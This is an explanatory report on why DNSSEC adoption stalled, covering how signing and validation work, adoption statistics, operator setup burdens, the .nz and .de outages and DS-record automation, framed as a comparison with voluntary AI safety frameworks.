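# Why DNSSEC stalled at partial adoption, and what that suggests about AI safety standards

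## What DNSSEC does and who must act for it to work

The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add to the internet's naming system a way for computers to detect forged answers when they look up names such as example.com. Engineers introduced DNSSEC in 1997, but most domain owners still do not use it. Why did adoption stall, and which of the causes recur when governments and researchers ask AI developers to adopt safety standards voluntarily?

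In *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards, Hoffman (2023) calls DNSSEC the best current practice for proving where naming data comes from and notes that no other IETF standard does this. He also reports that owners have signed fewer than 10% of the domain names used for websites. He attributes this to people often considering the value of DNSSEC lower than its cost, and the August 2026 draft of the revised document (Hoffman, 2026) repeats that explanation. It is probably true, but it doesn't specify who gets the value and who bears the cost. Several separate organisations have to act before DNSSEC protects anyone, and those doing the work are often not the ones it protects.

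### How a lookup works, and how a false answer gets in

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names into the numeric addresses that computers use to reach each other. The names form a tree. The root is at the top, top-level domains such as .com and .nl are below it, and domains such as example.com are below those. A zone is a part of the tree that a single organisation controls, and its authoritative servers hold the official copy of its records.

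A phone or laptop sends the name to a resolver, a server that does most of the lookup. The user's internet provider usually runs the resolver, though some people use a public one such as Google's. To find the address of www.example.com, the resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for example.com, which return the address. The resolver passes the address to the device and keeps a copy for a while, so that it can answer later requests for the same name immediately.

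DNS dates from the 1980s, when the internet was small and security was not a main concern of its designers. As a result, according to *DNSSEC*, an explainer from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, a resolver can check only whether a reply appears to come from the server it queried, which a sender can fake. If the resolver accepts a false reply, it stores the reply in its cache and keeps giving the false address to its users. Engineers call this cache poisoning. In ICANN's example, a bank's customers type in the correct name, arrive at a copy of the bank's site and enter their passwords.

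An attacker on the path between user and server can also intercept a query and substitute an answer, without changing any stored copy. *DNSSEC validation revisited* (2020), from APNIC, the organisation that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes state censorship as a common use of this technique and gives China's blocking of facebook.com as the example.

### Signatures and the chain of trust

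DNSSEC attaches digital signatures to the records in a zone. The zone's operator makes the signatures with a private key and publishes the matching public key so that anyone can check them. Because the signatures cover the data rather than the message that carries it, the operator can sign records ahead of time, and a record can be checked no matter which server delivers it.

An attacker who can forge an address can also forge a public key to go with it. DNSSEC guards against this by having the parent zone publish a fingerprint of the child zone's key in a DS ("delegation signer") record. The fingerprint for example.com is in the .com zone, signed with .com's key, and the fingerprint for .com is in the root zone, signed with the root key. The root has no parent, so resolver operators have to install the root key in advance.

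*A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem*, by Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, describes the full sequence of checks, which runs as follows for www.example.com.

1. The resolver starts from the root key and uses it to check the signature on the root zone's list of keys.
2. With those keys it checks the signature on the DS record for .com.
3. It fetches .com's keys and compares them with the fingerprint in that DS record. If they match, the keys are genuine.
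4. With .com's keys it checks the signature on the DS record for example.com.
5. It fetches example.com's keys and compares them with the fingerprint in the same way.
6. With example.com's keys it checks the signature on the address of www.example.com, and passes the address to the user.

A zone usually has two key pairs. The first signs only the list of keys, and the DS record holds the fingerprint of its public key. The second signs everything else. This split lets the operator keep the first pair's private key, which is more important, somewhere safer. A resolver does not repeat all six steps for every lookup, because it stores the keys for .com and reuses them.

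What happens when the sequence breaks matters more for the history of DNSSEC than what happens when it works. Arends, Austein and colleagues (2005), in *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements*, the core of the present specification, distinguish several outcomes. If every check passes, the answer is "secure". If a DS record shows that the domain ought to have valid signatures and a check fails, the answer is "bogus", and the user gets an error instead of an address. The error is the same whether an attacker forged the record or the operator merely let a signature expire. If the parent zone supplies signed proof that the domain has no DS record, the answer is "insecure", and an ordinary resolver accepts it unchecked, as it would have done before DNSSEC existed. (A fourth outcome, "indeterminate", covers a resolver with no key to start from.)

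The "insecure" outcome lets signed and unsigned domains coexist. The proof that a DS record is absent must be signed, because otherwise an attacker could delete the record from a reply and switch off the protection.

It also means that a domain's signatures protect the general public only if the parent zone has a DS record for that domain. Suppose an operator correctly signs every record in example.com, but nobody places a DS record in .com. A resolver working down from the root finds proof that there is no DS record, classes the domain as insecure and ignores the signatures. It then accepts an attacker's forged address, as it would for an unsigned domain. Arends and colleagues call such a domain an "island of security". Its owner could give the key to particular resolvers another way, but that would not protect people who use other resolvers. The operator still has to do all the work of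 signing. Chung and colleagues found that 30% of the signed domains they studied under .com, .net and .org had no DS record.

### Who has to act

The registry runs a top-level domain and maintains its zone. Verisign is the registry for .com. Registries often have no direct contact with the public. Registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell domain names and have direct access to the registry's systems. Resellers also sell names but pass the details through a registrar. The domain owner is the person or organisation that holds the name. The DNS operator runs the domain's authoritative servers and creates the keys and signatures.

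The operator can be any of several parties, and which one it is determines how many parties must pass along the DS record. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, a companion study by Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, also from 2017, maps four arrangements. In all four, the operator generates the DS record and the registry must publish it, but under the usual procedure only a registrar can submit it to the registry.

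| Who runs the domain's DNS | Path of the DS record | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Registrar → registry | 1 |
| Reseller | Reseller → registrar → registry | 2 |
| Owner | Owner → registrar → registry | 2 |
| Third-party operator | Operator → owner → registrar → registry | 3 |

A registrar that also runs a domain's DNS can sign the domain and submit the DS record itself. If the registrar offers this service, the owner may only have to tick a box. A reseller can also sign the domain, but it needs its registrar to pass on the DS record.

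Owners who run their own servers must create the keys, sign the zone and keep the signatures current themselves. They must also get the DS record to the registrar, which might accept it by web form, email or telephone. Some registrars provide no way to submit one, and domains registered through them cannot have working DNSSEC even if the owner does everything else correctly.

DNSSEC is awkward to set up when a third party runs the domain's DNS. A company such as Cloudflare, which runs DNS for customers who bought their names elsewhere, has the keys and the expertise but no authority to instruct the registrar. It has to ask the customer to copy the DS record from Cloudflare to the registrar. So the step that all the others depend on falls to the person least likely to know what a DS record is. If the customer bought the name from a reseller, there is a fourth handoff.

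Experts make mistakes here too. Chung and colleagues recount that in 2010 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet standards, was about to announce at a press conference that it had deployed DNSSEC on isoc.org. One person had dictated the DS record over the telephone and another had mistyped it. One of the researchers noticed the error shortly before the press conference.

DNSSEC also needs continuing maintenance. The operator has to renew signatures before they expire, and whenever it replaces the key that the DS record's fingerprint matches, a new DS record has to reach the parent zone by the same route. Sheng and Thomassen point out in *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* that before DNSSEC, an owner could set up a registration once, lock it and leave it alone.

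Engineers have tried to automate the process. Since 2014, a standard has let an operator publish the DS record it wants in the domain's own zone, where the registry or registrar can collect it. This works well for replacing a key, because the existing chain of trust proves that the request is genuine, but an attacker could forge the request for the first DS record, when there is no chain yet. *Automatic DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals from the Zone's Operator*, a July 2024 standard by Thomassen and Wisiol, addresses this by having the operator publish a second copy under its own domain, which is already signed. The registry or registrar verifies that copy and compares it with the first.

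Two years later, most owners still transfer DS records by hand. *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), a report by ICANN's security advisory committee (SSAC), describes automation as mostly absent where the DNS service and the registration come from separate companies that don't coordinate. The committee considers the manual process a significant obstacle to DNSSEC.

Someone also has to check the signatures, usually the resolver's operator, who may have no dealings with the domain's owner, registrar or registry. ICANN describes turning on this checking as easy, a matter of changing a few lines in a configuration file. DNSSEC protects users only when the domain is signed and their resolver checks the signature, so an owner who does everything right may still be protecting only a minority of visitors.

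### What DNSSEC leaves undone

DNSSEC does not encrypt anything, so anyone who can observe a query can still read which name the user looked up. Arends and colleagues present this as a deliberate choice, because the original designers of DNS assumed that its data was public and that everyone who sent the same query would get the same answer. DNSSEC also does not stop attackers from flooding a server with traffic, and it gives them a new way to overload one because checking signatures takes computation.

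Most phones and laptops do not check signatures themselves but rely on the resolver to do it. APNIC explains that the resolver reports a successful check by setting a single unprotected bit in its reply. An attacker between the device and the resolver can still alter the answer unless something else secures that connection.

The most important limit for demand is that a valid DNSSEC signature shows only that whoever controls the zone's key published the address, not that the server there is honest. A fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can sign it too. Even with the right address, the user relies on the network to deliver traffic to the right machine, and on TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, to prove the website's identity and encrypt the connection. DNSSEC is one of several protections, and a website owner deciding whether to adopt it already has some of the others.

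### Voluntary AI safety standards

A voluntary AI safety standard is a practice that AI developers promise to follow, or that others ask them to follow, with no legal penalty if they don't. The main example here is the safety framework, a policy a developer publishes on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These developers are mainly frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. A company might commit to test whether each new model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that could until adequate safeguards are in place. In the simplest case, one company writes the policy, runs the tests and decides what the results require, so nothing has to pass between firms as a DS record does. Outsiders also can't check that the company did what it promised the way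 they can check a DNSSEC signature with a key.

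## How far DNSSEC has spread

Anyone can check a DNSSEC signature, so researchers can measure adoption from the outside. They measure several things, and their results range from more than 90% to about half a percent. In 2023, 1,354 of the 1,464 top-level domains had a DS record in the root zone. In 2025, about 7% of all domains were signed and had a DS record in the parent zone (the signing rate), and about 36% of users had a resolver that checks signatures (the validation rate). Only about 1% of lookups involve both a signed name and a resolver that checks the signature.

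People in the industry often confuse the signing and validation rates. Ramil Mastiyev of Huawei writes in *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (CircleID, 2026) that most of them put adoption between 30% and 39%. That is the validation rate, which largely reflects what internet providers have set up for their customers. The 7% signing rate reflects what domain owners, registrars and DNS operators have done, so it better measures how many domains have adopted DNSSEC.

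### The curve from 1997 to 2026

Work on DNSSEC began after a researcher reported in 1990 that attackers could poison a resolver's cache. The IETF published the first specification in January 1997. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) says that "then nothing happened."

The IETF replaced that specification in 2005 with the one still in use. That year the RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, began signing its own zones. CircleID's *DNSSEC takes off in wake of root zone signing* (2011) lists the Brazilian, Bulgarian, Czech, Puerto Rican and Swedish registries among the other early adopters. Many registries waited for the root to be signed, because until then resolvers had no single key from which to check all the registries' zones.

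In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky disclosed a serious method of cache poisoning. The Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016) describes deployment as very slow until then and credits his disclosure with reviving interest. In 2010 the root zone's operators signed the zone, and registries that had been waiting began to sign their own.

| Year | Event | Top-level domains signed | Signed .com domains | Validation rate |
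|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | First specification | – | – | – |
| 2005 | Rewritten specification | – | – | – |
| 2008 | Kaminsky's disclosure | – | – | – |
| 2010 | Signing of the root | – | – | – |
| 2011 | | 69 | – | – |
| 2014 | | – | – | 8–9% |
| 2015 | | 617 of 795 | 491,000 | – |
| 2016 | | 1,358 of 1,518 | about 600,000 (0.5%) | about 15% |
| 2020 | | – | 1.5 million | 22% |
| 2023 | | 1,354 of 1,464 | 7 million (4.3%) | 30% |
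| 2025 | | – | – | 36% |
| 2026 | | – | 6.9 million (4.3%) | – |

The first two counts of top-level domains come from CircleID (2011) and CircleID's *Over 75% of all top-level domains (TLDs) now signed with DNSSEC* (2015). The .com figures for 2015 and 2026 come from the Internet Society (2015) and StatDNS's *TLD Zone File Statistics April 2026 Reports* (2026). APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) supplies the 2023 row and the .com figure for 2020. The validation rates are all based on APNIC's measurements.

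Signing has spread fastest among top-level domains, but their count is the least useful for judging whether DNSSEC stalled. ICANN has required new generic top-level domains (those not tied to a country) to sign since 2012, and hundreds have opened. In *DNSSEC Deployment among TLDs*, Lewis (2021) warned that this rule skews the curve and described the growth among country-code domains as more "organic". In November 2016, 47% of country-code domains had a DS record in the root. By February 2025, 65% were signed, according to *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights*, written for Cloudflare by Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues. Each domain beneath a signed top-level domain still needs to be signed separately.

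Signing has plateaued most clearly in .com, where the number of signed domains more than quadrupled between early 2020 and 2023 and then stopped growing. "Stalled" describes validation less well, because validation has kept growing, though more gradually, apart from a pause in 2017 and 2018.

### Counting signed domains

The simplest way to count signed domains is to read a top-level domain's zone file, which lists the domains below it and any DS records they have. StatDNS does this, and for .com the result is close to exact. But a DS record shows only that someone submitted a fingerprint, not that the domain's signatures are valid. Researchers also can't get the zone files of some large country-code domains, including .de and .nl, so they can't count every signed domain this way.

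Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, tested the signatures too. They assembled a list of 287.6 million domains from zone files, rankings of popular sites and public logs of website certificates. They then queried each domain's servers and its parent zone. They found:

- 268.1 million domains (93.2%) without DNSSEC;
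- 15.8 million (5.5%) with valid signatures and a DS record;
- 3.1 million (1.1%) with signatures but no DS record, the "islands of security";
- 640,000 (0.2%) that failed validation.

Nearly a fifth of the domains with some DNSSEC in place therefore got no protection from it. Not all of these were failed attempts. Wix, a company that builds and hosts websites, ran 1.15 million of the islands, and Misell and colleagues think it may have been testing DNSSEC where a mistake could not take customers' sites offline.

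Their 5.5% is below the 7% that APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives for 2025, and below the 8% in Jantzen and Thomassen's *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (2025). The certificate logs captured only 43% to 80% of the domains under each of the missing country codes. Most .nl domains are signed, so their absence probably lowers the 5.5% figure.

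A rough estimate of the share of domains that are signed falls between these numbers. Böck (2026), in *DNSSEC scans for insecure keys*, quotes Viktor Dukhovni as saying that one survey covered about 25 million signed domains. Dividing that by the total in CircleID's *DNIB Reports 392.5 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q1 2026* (2026) gives 6.4%. The true rate would be somewhat higher if the survey missed any signed domains.

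The signing rate is still rising, but very slowly. Osterweil (2026), in *DNSSEC, DANE & RPKI Deployments Around the World*, reported 795,410 more DS records at the end of February 2026 than in early October 2025. That is about 2 million a year, or roughly 8% of Dukhovni's 25 million. Total registrations grew by about 6.5% in the year to March 2026. If both trends continued, the signing rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

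Growth in the number of signed domains overstates DNSSEC's progress. Whisper's *2025 State of DNSSEC* (2025), which covers only generic top-level domains, is headlined "8% Growth in 2025". But the total number of domains grew almost as fast, so the signed share rose only from 4.6% to 4.7%.

A few companies account for much of the total. Google Domains, now part of Squarespace, signed its customers' domains by default and held 4.5 million of the 15.8 million validly signed domains that Misell and colleagues found. GoDaddy was the largest operator in the scan, with 56 million domains, of which 0.2% were validly signed. If GoDaddy signed a tenth of its domains, the worldwide rate would rise by more than a percentage point, an increase that would take over a decade at the present pace. The signing rate is therefore a poor measure of how many owners have considered DNSSEC and turned it down.

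It also gives an abandoned domain the same weight as a bank's. The Internet Society noted in 2016 that about 69% of domains under the new generic top-level domains were parked, meaning registered but with no real site. Owners of active sites seem to sign more often. Mastiyev checked 905 domains of well-known organisations in August 2026 and found DNSSEC on 34% of government domains (excluding those under the US government's signing mandate), 25% of financial ones, 7% of news sites and 3% of sports brands. He picked the sectors himself, so the sample can't represent the whole internet, but 11 of his 12 sectors were above 7%.

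### Counting users whose resolvers check

APNIC measures validation through online advertisements. When one of its ads appears, a script makes the user's browser try to fetch two web addresses. Each uses a domain name created for that one test, so resolvers can't answer from their caches and must ask APNIC's servers. One name has a valid signature and the other an invalid one. APNIC counts a user as validating if the user's resolver requests the keys for both names and the browser then fetches only the address with the valid signature.

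Some browsers fetch both addresses even though a resolver has requested the keys. Here one resolver probably rejected the bad signature, and the device then tried another that doesn't check signatures. APNIC classes these users as partly validating and leaves them out of the main figure. According to APNIC's *How we measure* (2023), the system shows 15 to 20 million ads a day, and APNIC weights the results by the number of internet users in each country because the ads reach some countries more than others.

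The validation rate is a good measure of what happens to users, but about 85% of them use the resolver their provider supplies rather than choosing one. In 2023 APNIC attributed about half of the 30% validation rate to the public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare. The worldwide rate jumps when a large provider turns on validation. It rose from 12% to 22% between spring 2019 and February 2020, and APNIC points in particular to Reliance Jio in India and Deutsche Telekom in Germany.

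The pause before that jump coincided with the first replacement of the root key. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) dates the change to 11 October 2018, a year later than first planned. A checking resolver that had not picked up the new key would have failed to answer any query. APNIC suspects that some operators switched checking off, or put off switching it on, until the change was over, though it has no statements from operators to confirm this. If it is right, those operators thought they could do without DNSSEC for a year.

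Validation has since grown in every region, though at different speeds.

| Region | December 2016 | October 2025 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 24% | 54% | +11 points |
| Europe | 20% | 48% | +8 points |
| Africa | 17% | 46% | +15 points |
| Americas | 23% | 37% | +4 points |
| Asia | 10% | 32% | +4 points |
| World | 15% | 36% | – |

Heavy use of Google's public resolver may help explain Africa's position. In 2016, 29% of African users already relied on it, twice the worldwide share, and some African providers sent all their customers there instead of running their own resolver.

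The differences between networks are larger still. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, gave figures for several in a 2025 talk (Huston, in *Some DNSSEC Measurements*). In Norway, Telenor had a validation rate of 98%, while its competitor Altibox had 4%. Altibox had turned checking off, as had Telkom in South Africa, now at 7%. Huston said providers had also turned it off in Romania (9%) and Portugal (10%). Over the same years, checking spread to 95% of users in Iceland, 90% in Mongolia, 85% in New Zealand and 60% in India. The worldwide rate has risen steadily, but it is a net figure, so it doesn't show that some operators tried DNSSEC and gave it up.

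Operators can also suspend checking for part of the internet. On 5 May 2026 the registry for .de, Germany's top-level domain, published faulty signatures, and resolvers that check signatures began rejecting answers for domains across .de. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes how Cloudflare and other resolver operators stopped checking .de until the registry had fixed the signatures. APNIC tests with its own domain names, so its validation rate would not reveal an exception like this.

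### Counting protected lookups

To estimate how often users with checking resolvers look up signed names, APNIC combined its validation rate with query records from 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public resolver. In 2024 about a third of users had a checking resolver, and 3.2% of the queries to 1.1.1.1 were for signed names:

1/3 × 3.2% ≈ 1.1%

So DNSSEC checking protected roughly one lookup in a hundred. This estimate assumes that people who use 1.1.1.1 look up the same mix of names as everyone else, and that people with checking resolvers look up signed names about as often as people without them. The second assumption has a limited effect, because the share could not have exceeded 3.2% even if every query for a signed name had come from a user with a checking resolver.

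That 3.2% is lower than the signing rate because the most queried names are unsigned. APNIC found in 2024 that 9.4% of the million most popular domains had valid signatures, but google.com, amazon.com and microsoft.com did not. In its 2023 data, 20 unsigned names received nearly 11% of all queries, more than three times as many as all signed names combined.

The same calculation gives 0.9% for 2023. For 2025, using Huston's figure of 3% of queries for signed names, it gives about 1.1%. Validation rose by six percentage points in those two years, but the share of lookups protected hardly changed. This is the strongest evidence that DNSSEC has stalled in everyday use, although the calculation gives a request for a fragment of video the same weight as a visit to a bank.

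Cloudflare publishes a smaller number for what it calls "end-to-end security", the share of queries where the domain is signed and the client either encrypted its query or was "DNSSEC-aware". The client is the phone, computer or other resolver that sends the query to 1.1.1.1. A client counts as aware if it sets a flag asking for DNSSEC data, whether or not it checks any signatures.

Cloudflare's resolver checks signatures by default for every client. The end-to-end figure still excludes a query whose answer Cloudflare has fully checked if the client neither encrypted the query nor set the flag. That figure covers the connection between the resolver and the user, which DNSSEC usually leaves unprotected, while APNIC's 1% covers whether anyone checks the signature at all.

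Belson and colleagues reported in February 2025 that nearly 90% of queries to 1.1.1.1 came from clients that were not DNSSEC-aware and that more than 80% were for unsigned names. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) gives newer figures from Cloudflare's public data. In September 2026, 10.4% of queries were for signed names and 10.1% came from DNSSEC-aware clients. TechnologyChecker also reports that 0.545% were "validated end to end", but Cloudflare (2025) labels the underlying dataset "end-to-end security".

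The 10.4% figure is also hard to interpret. The share stayed near 8% for over a year, jumped to 11.8% in August 2026 and then fell back. TechnologyChecker suspects that most of the jump came from a change in how Cloudflare classifies answers. Even 8% is well above the 3% that Huston reported from the same resolver in 2025. One possible reason is that Cloudflare also counts signed proofs that a name does not exist, which the root returns whenever someone mistypes a top-level domain.

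The end-to-end figure rose from 0.383% to 0.545% in the year to September 2026. The rise may have little to do with DNSSEC, because the figure also goes up when more people encrypt their queries, and more people did so that year.

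## The case that DNSSEC is too hard to set up and run

The simplest explanation for the stall, which Jantzen and Thomassen give in a February 2026 article for APNIC, is that many people who want DNSSEC fail to get it. They write that even an explicit request may fail because setup involves several companies with different forms and technical terms. Changing a key later takes more manual work and can easily cause "breakage". They compare this to how website owners got security certificates before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues them automatically, and they want similar automation for DS records.

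SSAC adds that the owner has to do clerical work for the DNS company they hired. A domain also works without a DS record, so an owner who gets stuck can stop there with no visible loss.

### The work, step by step

The DNS operator makes the keys, signs the zone's records, and keeps renewing the signatures before they expire. Software now handles most of this. *Automated DNSSEC* (Wisser, 2025), a slide deck for network engineers, marks renewing signatures as "solved". It also marks keeping the parent zone up to date as solved, "but not widely implemented (yet)".

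Owners struggle to get the DS record to the parent. The record has four fields: a number identifying the key, the signing algorithm, the method that produced the fingerprint, and the fingerprint, which is usually 64 or 96 characters long. Some registries require this record, while others require the public key and compute the fingerprint themselves. The operator often doesn't know which the registry requires, so it shows the owner both. SSAC reproduces one operator's page that gives the fingerprint method as a name ("SHA256") and the algorithm as a number (13), but registrars' forms may use names or numbers for either. An owner with fifty domains has to do this fifty times, because each domain needs its own DS record.

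Replacing the main key, the one whose fingerprint the DS record holds, takes careful timing. The usual method has four steps:

1. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one and signs the list of keys with both.
2. The new DS record goes to the parent, by the same route as the first.
3. The operator waits until resolvers have discarded their stored copies of the old DS record.
4. The operator removes the old key.

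If the operator removes the old key too soon, some resolvers will still hold the old DS record, find no key that matches it and reject the domain. Users of those resolvers get an error, but people whose resolvers don't check signatures reach the site as usual. The operator may therefore hear that the site is down while seeing it work normally.

Over 70% of the domains that Chung and colleagues studied kept the same main key for the whole 21 months, although the guidance at the time recommended a new one every year. Of those that changed it, 7% swapped the keys abruptly, without allowing for stored copies.

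### How a routine key change broke .nz

Experienced operators get the timing wrong too. In May 2023 the registry for .nz, New Zealand's top-level domain, made part of the country's internet unreachable for some users during its annual key replacement. The registry runs both .nz and the domains directly beneath it, such as .co.nz, so it did not need anyone else to pass along a DS record.

InternetNZ's *DNSSEC chain validation issue*, the registry's own report, traces the fault back several years. The registry has to keep an old key for at least twice as long as resolvers may store the DS record. In 2014 it cut that storage time from a day to an hour, and in 2018 it shortened how long it kept old keys to match. In November 2022 it moved to a new registry system that could not set a separate storage time for DS records and gave them the default of one day. The signing system was still set to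 keep old keys for a little over two hours, when it now needed to keep them for two days.

On 29 May 2023 the new key for .ac.nz, which universities use, became active at 09:18. The old key could not safely be removed until about 09:33 on 31 May, but it went out of use at 12:55 on 29 May, and the registry published the change at 13:00. At 22:45 the system automatically removed the old keys for .co.nz, .govt.nz and the other domains at that level, and the larger outage began.

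The registry's monitoring showed nothing wrong because its servers were publishing consistent records. The mismatch existed only in the caches of resolvers that other companies ran. Staff could see the full problem only when one of the registry's own resolvers hit it.

InternetNZ estimates that the outage affected fewer than 2% of users on average over about 13 hours, peaking at around 5% at midnight. The registry's council commissioned an outside review, *Report of External Review into .nz DNSSEC Chain Validation Incident*, in which McNeill and Dempsey (2023) put the share of New Zealand users whose resolvers check signatures at over 85%. Most of these users were unaffected because a resolver failed only if it had stored the old DS record and then fetched the new keys. McNeill and Dempsey judged the outage avoidable, but the staff had followed a procedure that worked in earlier years, and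 the outage was the first major failure in more than 25 years of running .nz.

The outage in Germany's .de on 5 May 2026 affected even domains that had never used DNSSEC. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) attributes the outage to software that the registry had written itself. The software should have made one key pair and loaded it into three secure hardware devices, but it made three different pairs with the same identifier. Only about a third of the resulting signatures matched the published key. The registry had tested the software with a single device, so the bug could not appear. Its checking tools detected the bad signatures, but its systems did not process the alerts correctly.

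Many of the signed proofs that a domain has no DS record were now invalid, so resolvers that check signatures rejected unsigned .de domains as well. The disruption lasted about three hours. Resolvers that did not check signatures worked throughout.

A DNSSEC failure can continue after a company turns DNSSEC off. Qrator's *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) describes how this happened to Slack, the workplace messaging company, which had already turned on DNSSEC for all its other public domains. On its third attempt at slack.com, a bug in Amazon's DNS service made resolvers reject the domain. Slack removed the DS record, but resolvers could keep their copy of it for 24 hours, so the company had to ask Google, Cloudflare and individual internet providers to clear their caches.

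### How often ordinary domains go wrong

Chung and colleagues collected daily records for about 147 million domains under .com, .net and .org from March 2015 to December 2016. They found that 31% of the domains that published keys lacked records needed for validation, nearly always the DS record, and that 39% had a main key weaker than the US standards agency recommended. More than 132,000 domains shared a single key, so anyone who stole it could have forged records for all of them.

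Most of the 31% came from a few hosting companies that signed their customers' domains but didn't complete the setup, though the figure is often taken as a measure of how many owners tried and failed. Loopia, a Swedish host, had signed 131,726 domains, only one of which had a DS record. By the study's figures, Loopia and three similar hosts accounted for roughly two-thirds of the missing DS records. An administrator at one of the four told the researchers, "I don't think DNSSEC has a high priority anymore".

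Cloudflare is a better test of what owners can manage, because its customers choose to turn on DNSSEC and then usually have to give the DS record to their registrar themselves. At the end of 2016, 40% of the signed domains on Cloudflare had no DS record. SSAC cites the same figure, from the companion study of registrars, as the share of attempts to set up DNSSEC that failed at a large operator.

By 2025 the figure for Cloudflare had fallen to 35%, going by the counts in Misell and colleagues. That overstates the failures, because it includes about 160,000 domains whose owners had turned DNSSEC on and later turned it off. Cloudflare keeps signing such domains to avoid taking them offline by accident. Without them, about 25% of the domains were unfinished, which is still a lot of owners who asked for DNSSEC and didn't get it.

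It is less clear that domains with a DS record have become more reliable. Misell and colleagues welcome a decrease in validation failures from about 2% in the 2017 study to 0.2% in their scan, but the first figure is a share of signed domains and the second is a share of all domains. Dividing their 640,000 failures by the 19.5 million domains with some DNSSEC in place gives a 2025 rate of 3.3%. The two studies count failures differently (the newer one includes unsigned domains with a leftover DS record), so this doesn't prove that errors have increased, but the comparison can't show a tenfold improvement either.

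### Taking the owner out of the exchange

The proposed cure is for the DNS operator and the parent zone to deal with each other directly. The IETF has built this up in a series of RFCs, its numbered technical documents:

- **RFC 7344 (2014)** covers changes to an existing DS record, which the parent collects from the domain's own zone and checks against the key it already trusts.
- **RFC 9615 (2024)** covers the first DS record, which the operator confirms through its own signed domain.
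- **RFC 9859 (2025)** lets the operator notify the parent that a request is waiting. Without this, the parent has to scan all its domains, typically once a day, and nearly every check finds nothing new. The notice needs no proof of identity, because the parent verifies the request before acting on it.
- **RFC 10026 (2026)** sets common rules for the parent. It must confirm that all the domain's servers publish the same request and that the domain would still validate afterwards, and refuse the change otherwise.

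The last of these, by Sheng and Thomassen, also recommends letting resolvers store a new DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes during the first few days. Under that rule, Slack could have backed out in minutes. Under the same rules, registries should not suspend automatic updates merely because an owner has locked the registration against changes, and should keep registrars informed of what they install.

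Automating DS records would not have prevented the .nz outage, where the DS records were correct but the registry's own system removed the old keys too soon. The .de fault was also in software that handled keys automatically. Automating DS records should prevent copying mistakes by individual owners, which break one domain at a time, but it does much less to prevent mistakes by a registry, which can break every domain under that registry.

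### Where ICANN's approval stands

About ten country-code registries collect DS records automatically. Jantzen and Thomassen list Switzerland (.ch), Costa Rica (.cr), Czechia (.cz), Liechtenstein (.li), Sweden (.se), Uzbekistan (.uz) and South Africa (.za). Cloudflare and GoDaddy already publish the requests for these records, so a supporting registry can act on them without the domain owner doing anything further.

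Verisign can't start doing this in .com without ICANN's approval, which registries of generic top-level domains need for new services. ICANN's (2026) draft contract for the next group of top-level domains requires registries to apply for permission to offer any service not already on their approved list. According to Jantzen and Thomassen, small differences between the country registries' systems were blocking approval for the generic domains, because part of ICANN's job is to make sure these domains work consistently.

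RFC 10026 resolved those differences in July 2026. SSAC then withdrew its earlier request for operational guidance because the guidance now existed. On 31 August it still recommended that ICANN support registries that want to automate, for example through a fast-track approval. ICANN already has a fast-track process for a few common services. Its *Fast Track RSEP Process* gives an expected time of about three weeks from application to the start of final authorisation.

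Preparation seems to have begun. In July 2026, Brown, an ICANN employee, drafted a way for registrars to switch a registry's automatic updates on or off for each domain (Brown 2026, *Delegation Maintenance Automation Status Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)*).

A registrar can collect the requests itself and send the DS records to Verisign through the normal channel, without waiting for any of this. Misell and colleagues knew of only two registrars that collected first-time requests automatically, and one of those used an older method that doesn't authenticate the requests.

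### Would easier tools raise adoption?

One problem with this explanation is that DNSSEC has become much easier to run, yet adoption has barely risen. Jantzen and Thomassen concede this but reply that the largest top-level domains still lack automation, the tool that matters most. With 159.4 million names, .com alone holds 42% of all domains, so automation elsewhere has a limited effect on the worldwide adoption rate.

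The 2025 scan suggests that automation would at first raise the signing rate only slightly, even if every registry adopted it. Misell and colleagues found 303,000 domains, or 0.1% of the total, that were correctly signed, had published a request and lacked only the DS record. Adding those records would raise the signing rate in their data from 5.5% to 5.6%. Adding one for every signed domain that lacked it, whether or not the owner wanted that, would raise the rate to 6.6%. The other 268 million domains had no DNSSEC, which the researchers conclude is the main barrier.

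That is strong evidence against the idea that many owners are stuck at the last step. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that DNSSEC is too hard, because an owner who reads the instructions and gives up, or hears about Slack and decides not to risk it, never signs anything. In a scan, that owner's domain looks the same as one whose owner has never heard of DNSSEC. Nobody seems to have counted the owners who were put off this way.

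Many countries that automate DNSSEC setup have high signing rates, but the .ch, .li and .se registries also give discounts for signed domains, so it is hard to tell how much easier setup contributes.

A change in .com could settle whether difficulty is what holds DNSSEC back, provided that the registry introduced automation without also paying for signatures. Cloudflare's customers would be the group to watch, because they could then get DNSSEC by changing one setting and would not have to copy a DS record. In 2025, 2.9% of all domains on Cloudflare were validly signed, and completing the unfinished setups would bring that to about 3.9%. Automation would also make it practical for Cloudflare to sign every customer's domain without asking. That could raise the rate far more quickly, but the increase would reflect Cloudflare's decision, so the test works only if owners still have to choose.

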